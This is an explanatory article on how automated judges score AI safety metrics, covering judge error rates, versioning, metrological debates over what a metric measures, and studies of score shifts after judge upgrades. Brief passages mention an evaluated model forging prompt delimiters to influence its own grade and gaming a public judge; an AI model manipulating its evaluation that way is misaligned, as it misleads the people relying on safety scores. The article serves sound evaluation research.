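# Versioning and disclosure of safety metrics scored by an automated judge

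## How an automated judge produces a published safety score

In AI safety evaluation, an automated judge is a model or classifier that scores text written by another model. Developers of large language models use judges to estimate, for example, how often a chatbot breaks a content policy. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate, uses a judge even though it regards human ratings as normally the best ground truth. *AILuminate* (2025) explains that human rating does not scale to a full test and makes repeatable verdicts hard to obtain. MLCommons uses a small number of human ratings to check the judge.

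Several well-known safety figures come from automated judges. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with that model, reports a metric called not_unsafe, for which grading models check that responses contain nothing OpenAI's policies disallow. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the main metric for the same kind of test is called safe completion rate. AILuminate's score is the percentage of a system's responses that AILuminate's judge classifies as violating. Anthropic has published mean scores for "misaligned behavior" from Petri, an open-source tool in which one model holds test conversations with the evaluated model and a judge rates the transcripts.

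A publisher wants to know a target quantity, such as the true share of responses that break a stated policy, but it publishes the share that the judge flagged. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that replacing the judge can change this score even when the responses stay the same. This can happen because of the number of steps between a response and the published percentage.

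### From test prompt to published table

AILuminate's official test set has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of twelve hazard categories such as hate or violent crime. The benchmark's software sends each prompt to the system under test, then passes the prompt and response to the judge, which labels the response violating or nonviolating. The score is the percentage of responses labeled violating, which MLCommons converts into one of five grades. The top grade, Excellent, requires a score of 0.1% or less, or at most 12 violating responses out of 12,000.

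MLCommons keeps the details of its judge confidential so that nobody can use it as a filter to get a perfect score. Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes the same step public. *Model Grading*, a page of the Inspect documentation, describes the default judge as a language model that receives a filled-in template containing the question, the evaluated model's answer, a criterion, and instructions to reason first and finish with "GRADE: C" (correct) or "GRADE: I" (incorrect). The grades mean something different in a safety test. In the documentation's sycophancy example, "correct" means that the response did not go along with a user's false belief.

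The judge writes its output in prose, and a parser has to find the verdict in it. Inspect uses a search pattern that takes the last grade in the text, so it ignores any grade the judge quoted earlier. Some outputs contain no readable grade, and Inspect leaves those responses out of the average. Other pipelines substitute a default. In a debate experiment by Yang and colleagues, two judges argued over which of two answers was better. The pipeline counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and did not log how often this happened.

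How a publisher counts responses without a readable verdict can change the violation rate a good deal. Suppose a judge flags 20 of 1,000 responses and returns nothing readable for another 50. The violation rate is 2.1% if the publisher drops the 50, 2.0% if it counts them as acceptable, and 7.0% if it counts them as violating.

If the judge returns a number instead of a word, a threshold turns the number into a verdict. A response with a violation probability of 0.6 is a violation at a threshold of 0.5 and acceptable at 0.7. The verdicts are then averaged, which involves further choices about which responses to count and how. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), which presents a benchmark of safety questions in Chinese, computes its unsafe-response rate only over responses with a settled safe or unsafe label, and counts three empty responses as safe refusals. The published table then gives one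 percentage for each model.

### The judge configuration

The judge configuration is everything that determines a judge's verdicts: the model snapshot, the prompt and rubric, the sampling settings, the score threshold, the parser, and, if there are several judges, the rule for combining their votes. Changing any of these can change the score.

A snapshot is a dated or hashed release of a model. A bare product name may instead point to the newest release, in which case the judge changes when the vendor releases an update. Evaluators can also change the judge themselves, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Tasks* shows how to do this in Inspect with a single command-line option. If the user names no grading model, Inspect uses the model under evaluation, so in a series run on those defaults the judge would change with each model because each would grade itself.

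The rubric is the set of written rules the judge follows, and the prompt is all the text around it, including whatever part of the conversation the judge sees. Both can change through a software update. For example, evaluators who upgraded Inspect got a new default judge prompt without editing anything. The default templates now mark the start and end of each field with a random code, which makes it harder for an evaluated model to forge those marks and influence its own grade. The UK AI Security Institute notes that the default prompts are about 150 tokens (word fragments) longer than in earlier versions.

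Temperature is the main sampling setting that controls randomness in the judge's output. At zero, the model picks its most probable next token, and at higher values it sometimes picks others. Inspect uses the provider's default settings, often a temperature of 1.0 and no fixed random seed, so grades on borderline answers can differ between runs. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but does not always remove it. This is not always possible, because Inspect drops the temperature setting for OpenAI models while they reason.

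### Classifiers, rubric judges and panels

Three kinds of judge are common. One is a small trained classifier, called a guard model, that only sorts text into safe and unsafe; Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are examples. How it applies the policy depends largely on its training data. It outputs a probability for each label, so the final label depends heavily on the threshold. *AILuminate* describes a tunable threshold based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the two labels. A 60/40 split has almost the highest possible entropy and a 99/1 split has very little, and low-entropy labels are more often right. MLCommons moves the threshold to trade false alarms against missed violations without retraining the classifier.

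A general model given a rubric is more flexible. Anyone can revise the policy by editing a paragraph, and the same model can rate deception in one test and sycophancy in the next. But more of the configuration can change, through edits to the prompt or parser or through the vendor's model releases.

In a panel, several judges score each response and their verdicts are combined. MLCommons adopted a panel partly because a single off-the-shelf judge might favour systems from its own developer. Its panel mixes fine-tuned classifiers with general models that follow a rubric. Methods of combining verdicts differ. Inspect requires more than half of the panel to agree, and judges without a readable grade still count towards the panel's size, so a response can go unscored if too few grades are readable. Microsoft's *Grader*, the documentation for a similar tool, describes averaging the judges' scores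 as the default and a majority vote as an alternative, with an adjustable pass mark. The two methods can give different results. If three judges put the probability of a violation at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, and the threshold is 0.5, the response counts as a violation under averaging because the mean is 0.57, but not under a majority vote because two of the three scores are below the threshold.

Panels also help less than one might expect, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues sampled one small model repeatedly on LLMBar, a deliberately difficult set of 419 comparisons between two answers. Accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if the models' errors were independent.

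### How judge errors enter the reported rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors on a yes-or-no question. Sensitivity is the share of truly violating responses that the judge flags. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags (many papers give its complement, specificity). The flagged responses are the true violations that the judge caught plus the acceptable responses that it mistook for violations, so on average:

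reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives this relation for model judges, using the share of "correct" answers instead of the share of violating answers that a safety metric reports. The correction that follows from it dates to 1978, when Rogan and Gladen showed how to adjust a prevalence estimate from an imperfect test.

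In a hypothetical example, judge A has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, and judge B is better on both counts, with 95% and 0.5%. For a model that truly violates the policy in 1% of its responses, the published score is 0.90 × 1% + 0.02 × 99%, or 2.88%, with A and 1.45% with B. If the developer switches from A to B and releases a successor that truly violates the policy in 2% of its responses, the published score falls from 2.88% to 2.39% even though the true rate has doubled and the method was correctly applied and calculated both times.

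| True violation rate | Judge A reports | Judge B reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00% | 0.50% |
| 1% | 2.88% | 1.45% |
| 2% | 3.76% | 2.39% |
| 10% | 10.80% | 9.95% |

If the developer had kept judge A, the series would have risen from 2.88% to 3.76%. The direction of the change would have been correct, but a doubling would have looked like a rise of less than a third.

The table also shows why rare violations are hard to measure accurately. At a true rate of 10%, both judges come close to the truth. At 1%, there are 99 acceptable responses for every violating one, so even a low false-positive rate produces many false positives. They account for 1.98 points of the 2.88% that judge A reports, or about two thirds. Switching to judge B raises sensitivity by five points, which adds 0.05 points to the reported rate, while the lower false-positive rate removes almost 1.5 points. Lee and colleagues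 give the true rate at which false positives and missed violations cancel, which works out to about 17% for judge A and 9% for judge B. Below that rate a judge overstates violations, and most safety metrics on well-trained models are far below it.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents that keep a memory of past tasks, compared its judge's verdicts with reference labels on 855 pairs. The judge caught 61 of the 62 confidentiality breaches, but it also flagged 95 of the 793 pairs without one. As a result, its verdicts gave a breach rate of 18.2%, when the true rate was 7.3%. For authorization breaches, the judge missed more (9 of 64) but raised only 26 false alarms, so its rate of 9.5% was much closer to the true 7.5%.

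OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns would be graded as violating the company's harassment policy, and adds that its automatic labels may lack precision for rare behaviours. A false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would produce 10 flagged turns per 100,000, more than the forecast rate, even if the model never harassed anyone.

A false-positive rate therefore sets a floor under the score. Even judge B would report a 0.5% violation rate for a system that never violates, which is above the 0.1% AILuminate allows for an Excellent grade. MLCommons designed its own judge to miss as few violations as possible, and acknowledges that it has a high false-positive rate as a result. The lower grades depend on the ratio of a system's score to a reference system's score, and *AILuminate* argues that this largely corrects for the judge's bias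 because both scores share it. The ratio corrects only part of the bias. If a system truly violates at 1% and the reference at 2%, the ratio is 0.5, just good enough for a Very Good. Judge A would report 2.88% and 3.76%, a ratio of 0.77, which earns only a Good.

The opposite failure is a judge that misses most violations. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines judges of agents that handle customer transactions and puts their sensitivity at roughly 0.2, counting failure patterns rather than single turns. Such a judge may report a violation rate close to zero whatever the agents are doing. Without independent human labels, a reader cannot set any upper bound on the true rate.

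If the error rates are known, one can solve the equation for the true rate. Judge A's 2.88% becomes (2.88 − 2) / (90 − 2), or 1%. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, uses a judge that flags too much and reports both the adjusted and unadjusted estimates. The error rates are hard to measure, however. Among 200 acceptable responses, judge A would flag four on average and judge B one, so a human check of that size is barely enough to distinguish the two judges. A single figure for agreement with human raters can't replace the error rates, because when 1% of responses are violations, a judge that flags nothing agrees with perfect raters 99% of the time.

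Error rates also depend on the material being judged. The judge in *Remembering More, Risking More* raised 2 false alarms on 186 pairs from one dataset and 58 on 252 from another. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that model judges tended to flag safe responses as unsafe. Three of the eight systems in that benchmark had a lower unsafe-response rate on jailbreak prompts, which are written to get past a model's safeguards, than on the same requests unmodified. Maple and colleagues list the judge's behaviour as one possible reason, along with genuine robustness and the systems failing to understand the altered prompts.

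## Whether the judge is part of the metric

In the example above, a developer switched from judge A to judge B, and its published violation rate fell although the true rate had doubled. There are two ways to describe the mistake. If the judge is part of the metric, the developer published values of two different metrics, which nobody should have compared, and the old series ends with judge A. If the judge is not part of the metric, the developer published two estimates of one quantity and should have corrected both for their judges' errors. The series can then continue, provided that somebody works out how large those errors were.

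Yang and colleagues use the term "evaluator-replacement ambiguity" for the difficulty of interpreting a changed score after the judge is replaced. The new judge may be more capable, have different biases, or fail on different material, or the pipeline may have parsed its output differently. Until the cause is known, it is unclear whether the change is evidence about the evaluated systems.

### The procedural view

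The argument for treating the judge as part of the metric starts with how a published violation rate is produced. The rate is the output of a procedure that runs from the test prompts to the final count of flags, and the judge is one of the steps. The metric's name has no meaning beyond that procedure, because nobody obtains the number in any other way. On this view, a developer who changes the judge therefore has a new metric, even if the label on the chart stays the same.

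The argument depends mainly on its premise about meaning, which comes from physics. Bridgman (1927), in *The logic of modern physics*, wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations", a position now known as operationalism. His main example was length. A surveyor can measure a house lot by laying a rod end to end, but for a large tract the surveyor sights angles with a theodolite and calculates the distances, assuming that light travels in straight lines. Bridgman held that these are two concepts and strictly should have two names. He let physicists keep the single word only because nobody had yet detected a numerical difference between the two methods, and he warned that the convenience might one day not justify the ambiguity.

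Bridgman met this problem in his own laboratory, where he produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). All the known gauges broke down at such pressures, so he had to devise a succession of new measures. He required a new method to agree with the old one, within experimental error, wherever both could work. Judges A and B fail this test because they give different rates for the same responses, so by Bridgman's standard the developer has no justification for keeping one name.

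Critics soon found that the premise implies too much. *Operationism again* recounts Bertrand Russell's reply, made a year after *The logic of modern physics* appeared, that if rods and triangulation give two concepts of length, then so do two rulers, or one person using one ruler on two occasions. This is a realistic concern for automated judges, whose grades can differ from run to run. Anyone who wants to call those runs the same procedure has to say which differences matter, which is hard to do without some idea of what the procedure is for.

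The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that operationalism would multiply concepts without end. It would also prevent scientists from modifying the criteria for a concept as they learn more, which they often need to do. Donald Gillies pointed out that if the method defines the concept, the method is automatically valid. A judge that never flagged anything would then be a perfectly valid measure of "the share of responses that this judge flags". Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his equation of meanings with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context".

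### The target view

The opposing argument is that the judge is separate from the metric. The metric's name refers to a quantity, such as the share of a model's responses that break a stated policy. Each response either breaks the policy or does not, so the quantity has a value whether or not any judge reads the responses. The judge's count estimates that value with some error, and a judge with smaller errors gives a better estimate of the same metric.

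Metrologists, who study measurement, call such a target a measurand. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.3 measurand*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology, defines it as the "quantity intended to be measured". The previous edition had "particular quantity subject to measurement". Under the newer wording, the quantity an instrument responds to can differ from the one its user wants to measure. A voltmeter, for example, can lower the voltage of the battery it tests, but the user can calculate the undisturbed voltage from the internal resistances of the two devices. Correcting a violation rate for the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate is a similar step. *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology* concludes from the newer wording that analysts must think clearly about what they are going to measure and state it at the start of any publication.

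According to JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.1 measurement*, measurement does not apply to nominal properties, which have no magnitude. "Violating" is a label of that sort, so a single verdict is not a measurement. But the same entry includes the counting of entities, so a violation rate qualifies.

Many safety metrics have vaguer targets than a policy violation. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the toxicity of language as an example of a construct, the social scientists' term for an abstraction that nobody can observe directly. Researchers infer a construct from something observable, using what they call an operationalization. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this distinction into machine learning, together with construct validity, which concerns whether an operationalization captures the construct. One of their examples is COMPAS, a tool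 that scores defendants in US courts for their risk of reoffending. Its documentation defines recidivism as a new arrest within two years, so a person who reoffends but escapes arrest is counted as not reoffending. Jacobs and Wallach argue that such mismatches are hard to anticipate when people treat the construct and its operationalization as one thing. The same point is the main complaint against the procedural view of a safety metric.

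Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, formalize the target view. A judge J takes an item x and a criterion c and returns a verdict J(x, c). The correct verdict is y*(x, c), which for the constructs they study is a fact about the item and does not depend on any annotator's opinion. A valid judge must meet two conditions: its verdict must stay the same when an edit to the item leaves the correct verdict unchanged, and it must change when an edit changes the correct verdict. Most tests of judges check only the first condition, and Chen and colleagues remark that a thermometer fixed at one reading would pass them.

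### When the policy changes and the judge model stays

Suppose 20 of a model's 1,000 responses break a policy, and the developer then edits the policy to exempt clearly fictional content, which covers 8 of the 20. With a perfect judge, the measured violation rate falls from 2.0% to 1.2%. Both figures are correct, so correcting for judge error cannot account for the difference. The target view explains it well, because on that view the edit changed what the developer is measuring, even though the same model does the judging.

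On the procedural view, the exemption also creates a new metric if the policy text is part of the judge's prompt, but so does correcting a comma in that prompt. If the judge is a trained classifier that doesn't take the policy as input, editing the policy leaves the procedure unchanged, so the series continues without a break. But the classifier still flags fiction, so the caption "share of responses that break our policy" is now false. The same problem can arise when the judge's prompt includes the new text, because the judge may keep applying the old standard.

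The target view requires telling a changed target from a better description of the old one, which is difficult. Say a policy forbids "instructions for making a weapon", and the developer adds "including instructions spread over several answers". If the developer had always meant to forbid these, the target is the same and the earlier labels were wrong. Otherwise, the target has changed. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish disputes over how to operationalize one understanding of a construct from disputes between different understandings, which they regard as disputes about values. A company's policy has several authors, who may not have agreed on what they meant. Appealing to the intended quantity can settle the question only if somebody wrote the intention down before the edit.

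### When the judge changes and the policy stays

This is the case with judges A and B, and the target view handles it better. It lets us say that B is the better judge and that the published fall hid a rise. Neither statement makes sense if each judge defines its own metric, because then both published figures are right. The procedural view soundly advises against comparing the numbers, but it gives a publisher no way to repair the comparison.

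The target view can be misused, though. Two estimates of the same quantity can have quite different errors, so a publisher isn't justified in plotting scores from two judges on one line just because the metric is the same.

A more basic weakness is the phrase "a better judge", because a judge can be better on one kind of material and worse on another. Yang and colleagues found a different model in first place on each of their three datasets of paired answers. A more capable judge also can't correct a badly posed question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) examines a system of several cooperating agents. The study was meant to count falsehoods that an agent asserted, but the judge looked for statements that contradicted the facts. An agent that repeats a teammate's false claim to report it produces a contradiction without asserting anything false.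 Three capable judges reproduced the error when their labels were scored in the original way. Upgrading the judge in such a study would give a more accurate count of contradictions, but not of asserted falsehoods. The mismatch was also larger under some experimental conditions than under others, so it biased the comparison between them.

Consistency is not enough to identify a better judge either. Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. At comparable settings, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that should have made no difference, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. The figures may not carry over to safety transcripts, but a judge there can also score highly on stability tests and still miss most changes in what it should measure.

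To call judge B better, then, a publisher needs correct verdicts that don't come from a judge. Chen and colleagues had human annotators decide which edits changed the correct verdict, and they used a different model family for writing the edits, checking them and judging them. Otherwise, they argue, the experiment would test a model against itself. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) likewise treat a safety score as a proxy whose target has to be measured independently. Existing labels may not be reliable enough for this. In five public label sets, Chen and colleagues could reproduce between 55% and 67% of the labels on paired answers from surface features, without any information about quality. A judge could therefore agree with such labels partly by relying on those features rather than on quality.

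### When no criterion exists outside the judge

Some scores are not based on a policy. An evaluator may ask a judge to rate transcripts from 1 to 10 for "concerning behaviour" without defining the numbers, so their meaning depends on the model. The target view is hard to apply in this case because JCGM states that measurement presupposes a description of the quantity suited to the intended use of the result, and no such description exists. If the old judge gave a transcript a 4 and the new one gives it a 6, nobody can say which was wrong, and sensitivity and false-positive rate are undefined.

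A model of judge versions by Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, makes the problem more precise. They write the score that version v gives to an object x as

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v)

where z(x) collects assessments of x on several criteria, w_v holds the weight of each criterion, b_v is an offset, and g_v is an increasing function that turns the result into a score. The subtitle of their paper is "the instrument changed, not the standard", which is the target view in brief. But suppose that a judge's rating depends on two criteria, deception and harm. Transcript P scores 8 for deception and 2 for harm, and transcript Q scores 3 and 7. A judge that weights deception at 0.7 and harm at 0.3 gives P a 6.2 and Q a 4.2. Its successor reverses the weights and gives P a 3.8 and Q a 5.8. If a written standard fixed the weights, at least one of the judges would be in error.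 Without one, the weights inside the judge are the only standard there is, and replacing the judge replaces the standard.

The procedural view suits this case, and it has a precedent in chemistry. CCQM (2019), a report from the international committee for chemical and biological measurement, discusses method-defined measurands, such as crude fibre in food. It quotes an ISO standard's definition of these as quantities for which "only results obtained by the same procedure can be compared". A 1–10 rating of concerning behaviour could be a quantity of this type, in which case changing the judge would change the quantity being measured.

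However, the committee does not accept every such quantity into its system of international comparisons. Among other things, the method must be internationally agreed and provide a reference point that is stable over time. Moisture in grain fails on stability because national oven methods vary widely. Protein in blood, as measured with antibody test kits, fails because the kits give different results and no agreed reference method exists. A rating that depends on one vendor's model looks much like the test kits, and the metric would last only as long as the vendor kept that model available.

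The metric's name also matters. The Kjeldahl method is used to report the protein content of food, but it measures nitrogen, which the analyst multiplies by a conversion factor that depends on the type of food. CCQM recommends defining the measurand more narrowly, as the amount of nitrogen. An equally careful publisher would label its chart "mean rating by this judge under this prompt", and most readers would lose interest, because they wanted to know about concerning behaviour. Gillies's objection applies fully to this label, because even a judge that gave every transcript a 3 would be a perfect measure of its own ratings.

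Outside evidence can reduce the problem. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies the framework of Jacobs and Wallach to model judges, lists several components of construct validity, three of which can be tested without knowing the correct score for each transcript. Convergent validity requires the ratings to correlate with other measurements, such as the judgments of human investigators. Predictive validity requires them to predict something observable, perhaps later incidents. Hypothesis validity requires them to support what people already know, so a model deliberately trained to deceive should score higher than the model it was made from. These checks can't show whether a transcript deserves a 4 or a 6, but they would detect the judge that always gives a 3.

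### Recording the target and the judge separately

Each view fails on a different case, so one remedy is to use both. JCGM lists the description of the quantity separately from the measurement procedure and the calibrated measuring system, so one can change while the others stay the same. A publisher can similarly identify every score by two entries, one for the target quantity and one for the judge configuration.

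This requires a test for whether an edit to the policy changes the target. Chen and colleagues sort edits to a judged text by whether they change the correct verdict. They note that even a two-word change can alter the verdict, while a rewritten paragraph may not. The same test can apply to policies. If careful people using the new text would label some responses differently, the target has changed, even if the overall rate stays the same because the newly added violations equal those removed. If they would label every response as before, the edit affects only the configuration.

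| What the publisher changes | Target | Judge configuration | What a reader can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a fiction exemption to the policy and the judge's prompt | New | New | Nothing, until someone labels the old outputs under the new policy |
| Adds the exemption but keeps a trained classifier | New | Unchanged | The flag rates, but only as flag rates; the classifier's error rates no longer apply |
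| Reorders the rubric without changing any correct label | Unchanged | New | Rates corrected for the errors of each configuration |
| Replaces judge A with judge B | Unchanged | New | Rates corrected for the errors of each judge |
| Replaces the judge behind a 1–10 rating that has no criterion | New | New | Nothing directly |

Two entries help most in the classifier row. A publisher that tracked only the judge would report no change, and one that tracked only the policy might assume that the scores already reflected the exemption. With both entries, a reader can see that the policy changed but the judge did not. In the last row the two entries always change together, because the configuration is the only definition of the target.

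### When the judge fills gaps in the policy

The most serious objection to this scheme is that the two entries overlap. A rubric states the target and is also part of the judge's prompt. No rubric covers every case, so the judge decides the rest. A judge that works from a rubric therefore partly defines the quantity it is supposed to estimate.

Physical measurement has a milder version of the problem. In *On the Measurand Definition*, Mari (2006) gives the example of a drilled hole, where "the diameter" is an adequate definition for rough work but not for precise work, because the hole is not a perfect circle and has no single diameter. A better instrument cannot remove this uncertainty, because it comes from the incomplete definition. Mari notes that a radical operationalist would have to reject this account, since they hold that the measuring operation itself defines the diameter.

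The uncertainty in a safety metric can be as large as the score. Suppose that, of 1,000 responses, 10 clearly break the policy, 970 clearly do not, and 20 could be classified either way under the policy's wording. Any violation rate from 1% to 3% is then consistent with the policy. A judge that flags the 10 clear violations and 5 of the ambiguous responses reports 1.5%, while one that flags the same 10 violations and 15 ambiguous responses reports 2.5%. Neither judge has made an error, and the formula that corrects for judge error does not help because the policy does not define a single true rate.

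Human labels do not fully remove the difficulty. Annotators who settle the 20 open responses by majority vote are making a policy choice, and another group might settle them differently. Chen and colleagues counted an edit as changing the correct verdict only if annotator agreement was at least 0.75. That rule is sensible for an experiment, but a published safety score cannot leave out disputed responses so easily, since some of the failures that matter may be among them. A rubric can also become fitted to a particular judge. If evaluators revise the wording until one model agrees with their labels, some of the final phrasing may reflect how that model interprets text, and another model may interpret it differently.

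The objection limits the scheme but does not defeat it, because it applies only to responses that the policy does not clearly classify. A publisher can estimate how many there are by asking several people to apply the policy without seeing the judge's verdicts. If 2 responses in 1,000 remain in dispute and 30 are clear violations, the judge can do little to define the metric. If 20 remain in dispute and only 10 are clear violations, the judge's reading of the policy can contribute more to the score than the clear violations do. With the 1–10 rating, nearly every transcript is open to interpretation, so the procedural view is correct in that case.

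A publisher whose policy leaves many cases open can decide them and write the decisions into the policy, but the metric then has a new target to measure. Jacobs and Wallach want people to debate such choices openly as questions about values, because technical language makes the choices harder for the people they affect to follow. If the publisher leaves the open cases to the judge and later replaces the judge, it changes its working policy without anyone having decided to.

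## What happens to scores when the judge is replaced

Zhang and Yang compared five pairs of judges and found that newer models did not consistently grade more strictly, contrary to a common assumption. Three of the replacement judges were more lenient on average, one was stricter, and the fifth seemed stricter, but the difference could have been chance. This unpredictability makes it harder for a publisher to plan for a new judge. The judges scored research proposals, not safety transcripts, but the experiment is a useful starting point because it mostly compares successive releases of the same models on identical text.

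### Three upgrades and a frozen pool of proposals

Zhang and Yang assembled 348 proposals based on submissions to machine-learning conferences from 2022 to 2026, with soundness ratings from human reviewers. They set aside 48 as anchors, a fixed test set of 12 clean proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 ordinary ones. The other 300 formed the pool, and most of the results come from 220 of them.

The three main comparisons used open-weight models, which anyone can download and identify by a hash: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2. Both versions in each pair received the same proposals, rubric and sampling settings, so any difference in scores came from either the new weights or random variation between runs. Zhang and Yang measured that variation by having each judge score the proposals twice.

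They also preregistered the study. Before collecting judge output in each of six stages, they fixed the prompts, analysis code and tests, and they logged 17 later amendments. Preregistration matters here because, with so many possible comparisons, some will look striking by chance. In one unplanned analysis, for example, giving both judges a list of a proposal's defects seemed to narrow the gap between them, but the effect did not appear in a preregistered repeat with the Mistral pair.

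### Shifts, reorderings and lost resolution

In Zhang and Yang's model of a judge, described earlier, upgrading the judge can change its offset, its weights on the criteria, or the final step that produces the score.

If only the offset changes, all the scores move in the same direction and the items stay in order. Zhang and Yang call this a change of origin, and a publisher can in principle convert the old scores to the new scale. If the weights change, some items change order, as transcripts P and Q did in the earlier example. No conversion formula can then reproduce the new scores, because two items with the same old score may have different new ones. If the last step flattens, the judge gives nearly everything the same score, and this loss of resolution leaves no useful scores to convert.

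The table gives the results for the three upgrades. Shifts are in standard deviations (SD) of the scores. Kendall's τ compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

| Upgrade | Mean shift, anchors | Mean shift, pool | Kendall's τ, old and new judge | Top 30% replaced | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% | 18% |
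| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter (interval includes zero) | 0.51 | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% | 86% |

The change in Qwen's scores comes closest to a constant shift. The shift was almost the same on the anchors and the pool, and the new version was more lenient on weak, middling and strong proposals alike. But 37% of the proposals in the top 30% changed, so correcting only the mean would still leave many individual scores wrong.

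The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the pool the same score. Its average score was also higher, but the more important change was that its scores had almost stopped distinguishing between proposals. The problem arose when the judge turned its assessment into a number, not when it read the proposals. It wrote specific reasons for each one, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, its lists separated the flawed anchors from the clean ones better than its predecessor's did.

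That failure also depended on the prompt and the kind of text being scored. Changing the temperature made no real difference, but rewording the rubric without changing its meaning raised the spread of the new version's anchor scores from 0.31 to 0.53, compared with 0.94 for the old version. When the same two versions reviewed computer code, the new version's scores did not collapse, though they were 0.79 SD more lenient. A publisher therefore can't assume that a model that worked well with one prompt or kind of text will work well with another.

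Single scores are noisy, so the table's turnover range of 37% to 59% overstates the effect of the new weights alone. When the same judge scored the pool twice, between 24% and 29% of the top 30% changed for the two Qwen versions, and 38% for the old Mistral. Zhang and Yang estimate that the upgrades added 12 points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. In their analysis, total turnover is 34% to 52%, slightly lower than in the table. The Mistral figure means little anyway, because 93% of proposals share one score. At most 7% can score higher, so the tie-breaking rule fills at least three quarters of the top 30%.

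### Whether the new judge simply knows more

Zhang and Yang tested whether the gap arises because a newer model recognizes methods or datasets that its predecessor had never seen. They gave both versions the same short packets of neutral facts about each proposal, which should close the gap if that explanation is right. The gap narrowed by only 0.06 SD, and the results ruled out effects of 0.14 SD or more. Packets of irrelevant facts had at least as much effect, which suggests that the judges were reacting to the format. However, the factual packets touched on only about 5% of the weaknesses that reviewers had identified, so better information might have had a larger effect.

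In a later exploratory analysis, another model compared the written reasons of the old and new judges. When a proposal's score had changed by at least one point, the reasons had the same substance in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. In most of the other cases, the new judge cited different defects. The new Qwen cited more defects per proposal than the old one but gave higher scores, so a judge whose explanations list more problems will not necessarily flag more responses. No human checked the model's comparison, so the percentages are rough.

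Switching to a judge from a different model family was at least as disruptive. Across twelve such pairs of judges, the mean score shifted by up to 1.6 SD, and between 40% and 77% of the top 30% changed.

### Why a stable mean does not show a stable judge

When Zhang and Yang divided the proposals into thirds by the reviewers' overall ratings, the new version of Gemma was 0.80 SD stricter than the old one on the weakest third, 0.20 SD more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 SD more lenient on the strongest. These shifts largely cancel in the average, so the mean shift on the pool was only 0.11 SD, small enough to be chance. A publisher that compared only the averages could conclude that the upgrade had changed nothing.

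Changes in scores caused by upgrading the judge don't cancel out when the scores are used to compare two groups. If one laboratory's proposals were all in the weakest third and another's were all in the strongest, the upgrade would widen the gap between the laboratories by 1.23 SD, even if neither changed its proposals. A chart of safety scores makes the same kind of comparison between an old model and its successor, or between competitors.

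Gemma 4 was also the better judge on the available evidence. Its scores correlated with the reviewers' soundness ratings at 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five open-weight judges. An upgrade can therefore improve the measurement and still make the old scores unusable for comparison.

Zhang and Yang also compared two dated OpenAI snapshots, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. This time the mean shifted, with GPT-5.5 stricter by 0.45 SD on the anchors and 0.73 SD on the pool. The anchors therefore understated the change, whereas they had overstated Gemma's. With acceptance set at a score of 6, the two snapshots disagreed on 12.5% of the anchors and 33% of the pool. Both still separated clean proposals from flawed ones well. In the fifth pair, moving from DeepSeek's "flash" model to its larger "pro" model made scores on the same anchors 0.42 SD more lenient. Zhang and Yang treat these two results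 as descriptive because vendors can alter how they serve even a dated model.

### Upgrades that do not improve accuracy

People usually upgrade a judge because they expect more accurate verdicts. Yang and colleagues tested that expectation on four datasets, using as judges four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. Three of the datasets, LLMBar, PandaLM and a sample from Chatbot Arena, contain pairs of answers for which people had recorded a preference. The fourth has 200 answers to technical questions, graded on three levels.

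Yang and colleagues made 18 comparisons between neighbouring judges using McNemar's test. The test uses only the items that one judge gets right and the other gets wrong, and shows whether either judge is right on more of them than chance would explain. With 18 tests, one or two may look significant by luck, so they applied a correction. Only two differences remained significant. Both were between the Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The larger model raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7% and also did better on Chatbot Arena. No MiniMax release differed significantly from the one before it, even without the correction. On PandaLM, the largest Qwen3 model scored 76.9% and the smallest 77.9%.

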